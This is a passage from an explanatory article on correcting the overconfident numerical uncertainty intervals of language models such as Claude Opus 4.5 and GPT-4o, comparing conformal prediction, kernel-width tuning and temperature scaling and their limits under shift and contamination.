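All these corrections assume that errors on new questions will resemble those on the old ones. That assumption can fail badly, as it does for Claude Opus 4.5, whose intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide on forecasting questions but 3.5 times as wide on population statistics. Its 95% intervals for population statistics contained the truth 42.6% of the time, and widening them by a factor of 1.6 would raise coverage to only about 63%, assuming normal errors. Widening the forecasting intervals by a factor of 3.5 would raise their coverage to nearly 100%, but they would be about twice as wide as necessary.

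A correction for one model doesn't transfer to another either. Opus's factor of 3.5 would raise Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage on the same population questions from 9.5% to about 32%. Gong and Castro Fernandez warn that a new prompt or a different quantity also requires retuning. The analyst can reuse the known answers for a new model, but has to ask it all the questions again.

Forecasts pose a further problem because the known answers in the calibration set are all about the past. If some of those answers were in the model's training data, its errors on the calibration set will be smaller than its errors on next year's deficit, and the corrected intervals will still be too narrow. Questions resolved after the model was trained avoid this problem, but few exist for a new model.

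Even when the new questions resemble the old ones, the guarantee holds only on average across all of them. Scaling by the stated width adapts the intervals to each question's difficulty only if the model states larger widths for harder questions. GPT-4o usually states a standard deviation of 0.1, which carries almost no information about difficulty, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't add any. The sceptics' strongest point is that the correction can show how inaccurate the model is on average, but not which questions it is most inaccurate on.

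### Which measures can improve

| Correction | Sign accuracy | Information content | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | no change | depends on the density that the analyst assumes | reaches the chosen level on average |
| Tuned kernel width | no change (78.8%) | 1.73 to 0.27 nats | 59.9% to 89.2% |
| Temperature scaling | no change if the best guess is the likeliest value | can improve | can improve |
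| LEAP | can change | can change | can change, but not measured |
| Training with a scoring rule | can change | can change | within 0.03 of the 90% level, after a further correction |

The first three corrections don't change the best guess. Suppose a model estimates a correlation as 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.5, and the true value is −0.1. Tripling the width gives an interval from −0.3 to 0.9, which contains the truth. A user who acts only when the interval excludes zero will no longer act on the wrong sign, but a user who has to choose a sign will still choose the wrong one.

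Known answers could also help correct the best guesses, if these err in a consistent direction. On the health questions in the study by Hobor and colleagues, the median guess was 18% and the median true value was 40%. A symmetric interval around 18% that reaches 40% also extends down to −4%, so much of the extra width is wasted. Estimating the typical shortfall from the calibration set and adding it to each guess would allow narrower intervals with the same coverage. A similar shift might correct the sign of some weak negative correlations that GPT-4o predicted to be positive. Sign errors without a consistent direction would remain, because correcting them requires better information about the individual pair.
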